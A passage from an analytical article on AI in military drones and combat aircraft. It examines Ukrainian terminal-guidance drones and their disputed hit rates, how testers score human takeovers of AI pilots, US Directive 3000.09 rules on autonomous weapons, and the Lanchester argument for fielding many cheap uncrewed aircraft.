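Ukraine has used learned software in combat on a much larger scale, mainly to steer small attack drones over the last part of their flight, which Forces News puts at 500 metres. An operator flies the drone to the area and picks a target on the video screen. The software then tracks the target and steers the drone towards it.

This helps because Russian jammers often protect valuable equipment by blocking radio signals within 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 20 metres a second takes 15 seconds to cross 300 metres, and the operator may be unable to steer it during that time. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report from a Washington think tank, describes a module costing $50 to $100 in which one algorithm tracks the target, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps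 adjusting the target's outline. Such guidance became common on short-range drones in 2025 and on medium-range ones in 2026, according to Trench Art.

Published success rates and their sources vary widely. In DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), the figure for Helsing's older HF-1 comes from a sergeant who spoke to DW. Militarnyi's *WELT* summarises a German newspaper's report on the newer HX-2, and that report cites a Ukrainian document. United24 Media repeats figures that Axios published for a US Army exercise in Lithuania. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* attributes the figure for another drone, the Hornet, to a Russian Telegram channel.

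| Drone | Reported success | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Small drones without terminal guidance | 10–15% | Operators' estimates |
| The same, with highly skilled operators | 30–50% | Operators' estimates |
| Drones with autonomous navigation | 70–80% | CSIS's interviews |
| HF-1 | Over 50% | One sergeant |
| HX-2 at the front | 5 of 14 | Ukrainian document |
| HX-2 in Lithuania | 15 of 17 | Exercise results |
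| Hornet | Over 80% | Russian Telegram channel |

CSIS's figures are the most widely quoted. It writes that autonomous navigation makes strikes three to four times as likely to succeed, raising the rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. Those ranges imply an increase of 3.5 to eight times. Skilled operators achieve 30–50%, and compared with them the rate is closer to double. CSIS based its analysis on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, some of whom sell the technology, and does not say how many missions the rates cover. It also counts a strike within a "reasonable radius" as a hit, which may leave a tank damaged but not destroyed. Breaking Defense (2025) and others have repeated the result without adding new evidence.

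CSIS also reports that a target now takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. If each drone has a probability p of hitting, the average number of drones per hit is 1/p, which is 1.3 when p is 75% and 8 when p is 12.5%. The drone counts may therefore be the hit rates expressed differently, not an independent measurement.

The HX-2 results at least include the number of attempts. The 95% confidence interval for the true hit rate is 13% to 65% for 5 hits in 14 attempts, and 64% to 99% for 15 in 17. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference, so conditions at the front, or the drones used there, were probably worse. Helsing reports a hit rate of nearly 100% in other trials outside Ukraine, but told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front to judge their performance there.

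Many HX-2 failures were unrelated to learned guidance. Militarnyi reports that only 25% of the drones could launch in one front-line test, because of catapult faults. Some of the drones tested lacked the AI parts for terminal guidance, according to The Defense Post's *Ukraine, Germany Pause Further Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Technical Issues*. Helsing disputes that report, saying it relied on an unverified internal document. If a quarter of drones launch and 36% of those hit, only 9% of all the drones succeed, so a success rate is hard to interpret unless it is clear whether it covers all drones or only those that launched.

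Loss rates are less informative for these drones, since most destroy themselves when they attack. The number that hit something they shouldn't have is more important, but none of these sources gives it. A drone commander told DW that the HX-2 can't detect whether a target has already been destroyed. CSIS describes other software that can recognise civilian cars and minivans as possible targets. Soldiers use such vehicles, but recognising a minivan doesn't reveal who is inside. If the radio link fails after the operator confirms the target, nobody can call off the strike when a family comes into view.

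### How testers score a human takeover

Counting takeovers gives a small correction the same weight as a narrowly avoided collision. In Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025), Joslin, a former military and FAA test pilot, describes a scale called PIRS for rating takeovers by severity. The evaluator answers yes-or-no questions about whether the pilot had to intervene, whether the flight could continue and whether people or the aircraft were in danger. The answers lead to a rating of normal, abnormal or emergency, with further levels of severity.

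To refine the score, the evaluator then records whether the human pilot used an existing checklist or had to improvise. Suppose an AI pilot turns towards another aircraft and the human takes over. If a standard avoidance procedure works, testers know how to handle that fault next time, but if the human has to invent a manoeuvre, they have found a danger nobody had planned for.

Joslin also wants testers to check whether each intervention was necessary. If human pilots take over 12 times in 100 flights and a review finds that five takeovers were unnecessary, the AI pilot needed correcting seven times. Reviewers have to estimate what would have happened if the human had not taken over, perhaps by replaying the flight in a simulator. They may also miss faults that the human pilot never noticed.

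For an uncrewed aircraft, the person who takes over may be on the ground or in another jet. If two aircraft fly toward each other at 250 metres a second each, the gap between them shrinks by one kilometre during a two-second delay, so a correct intervention can come too late. The scale also suits flying better than tactics. An evaluator can see a near collision, but a poor choice of target may endanger nobody in a test with simulated weapons.

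One remedy Joslin suggests is giving the AI system more opportunities to learn. This may correct the fault, but the new version will need its own takeover scores.

### What US policy requires before a weapon selects targets

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. As revised in January 2023, the directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban such weapons or require a person to approve every strike.

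Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt. The attacks on Go programs suggest how hard this could be. Developers must also show that the weapon will stay within the time and area the commander intended or, if it cannot, will stop or ask for further instructions. The directive sets no numerical limit on attacks against the wrong target.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before formal development and again before use in the field. The deputy defence secretary can waive this approval requirement in urgent cases, but not the legal review. Some systems are exempt, such as human-supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden attacks.

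Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected count as semi-autonomous and don't need the senior review. The Ukrainian drones whose operators choose the target on screen would probably qualify. The US Air Force also calls its CCAs semi-autonomous, but it uses the word for the aircraft as a whole, so we can't tell from the label who would choose their targets. According to the Aerospace America article, a person is expected to approve each missile release, which is stricter than the directive.

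### The case for numbers

Supporters of cheap combat aircraft base their case on the losses they expect. The Aerospace America article cites a warning by General C.Q. Brown, then head of the US Air Force, that a war with China could bring losses on the scale of the Second World War. Training a human fighter pilot takes years and costs millions of dollars, so the United States could not replace its pilots quickly. With uncrewed aircraft, it could send more planes into defended airspace while putting fewer pilots at risk.

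The British engineer Frederick Lanchester gave the argument for numbers a mathematical form in 1916. If every aircraft can fire at every opponent, the strength of a force is

q × N²

where N is the number of aircraft and q is how quickly each one destroys opponents. Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more aircraft. For the price of one F-35, the Air Force could buy about three CCAs. If they were equally hard to shoot down, each would need to be only a ninth as effective as the F-35 for the three to match it.

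Under the same formula, if one of three CCAs fails to do its job, the group's strength falls from 9q to 4q, a loss of more than half. If all three run the same software, they may all fail at once. Cheap aircraft make individual losses affordable, but a plan that depends on numbers still needs most of the aircraft to work. Real air battles don't fit the formula exactly, since aircraft can hide, run out of missiles or leave.

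Pilots will fly close to these aircraft, which gives them another reason to care about dependability. Bradley welcomes the aircraft as the kind of wingman he always wanted, although he now works for a company that sells the software. He also says it is hard to build software that works in real combat and not only on a test range. The Aerospace America article, co-written by a serving F-16 pilot, questions whether simulators reflect real combat well enough and expects high-risk decisions to need human judgement for the foreseeable future.

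One proposal is to let pilots adjust how much freedom a drone has. The drone could search an area while a person monitors it, but it would need approval to fire. This makes an attack on the wrong target less likely, as long as the pilot has time to check and the radio link works. If the enemy jams the link, the drone must either hold its fire or fire without approval. Holding fire gives up much of the capability the air force paid for, while firing without approval relies on target selection that nobody has yet shown to be dependable enough.
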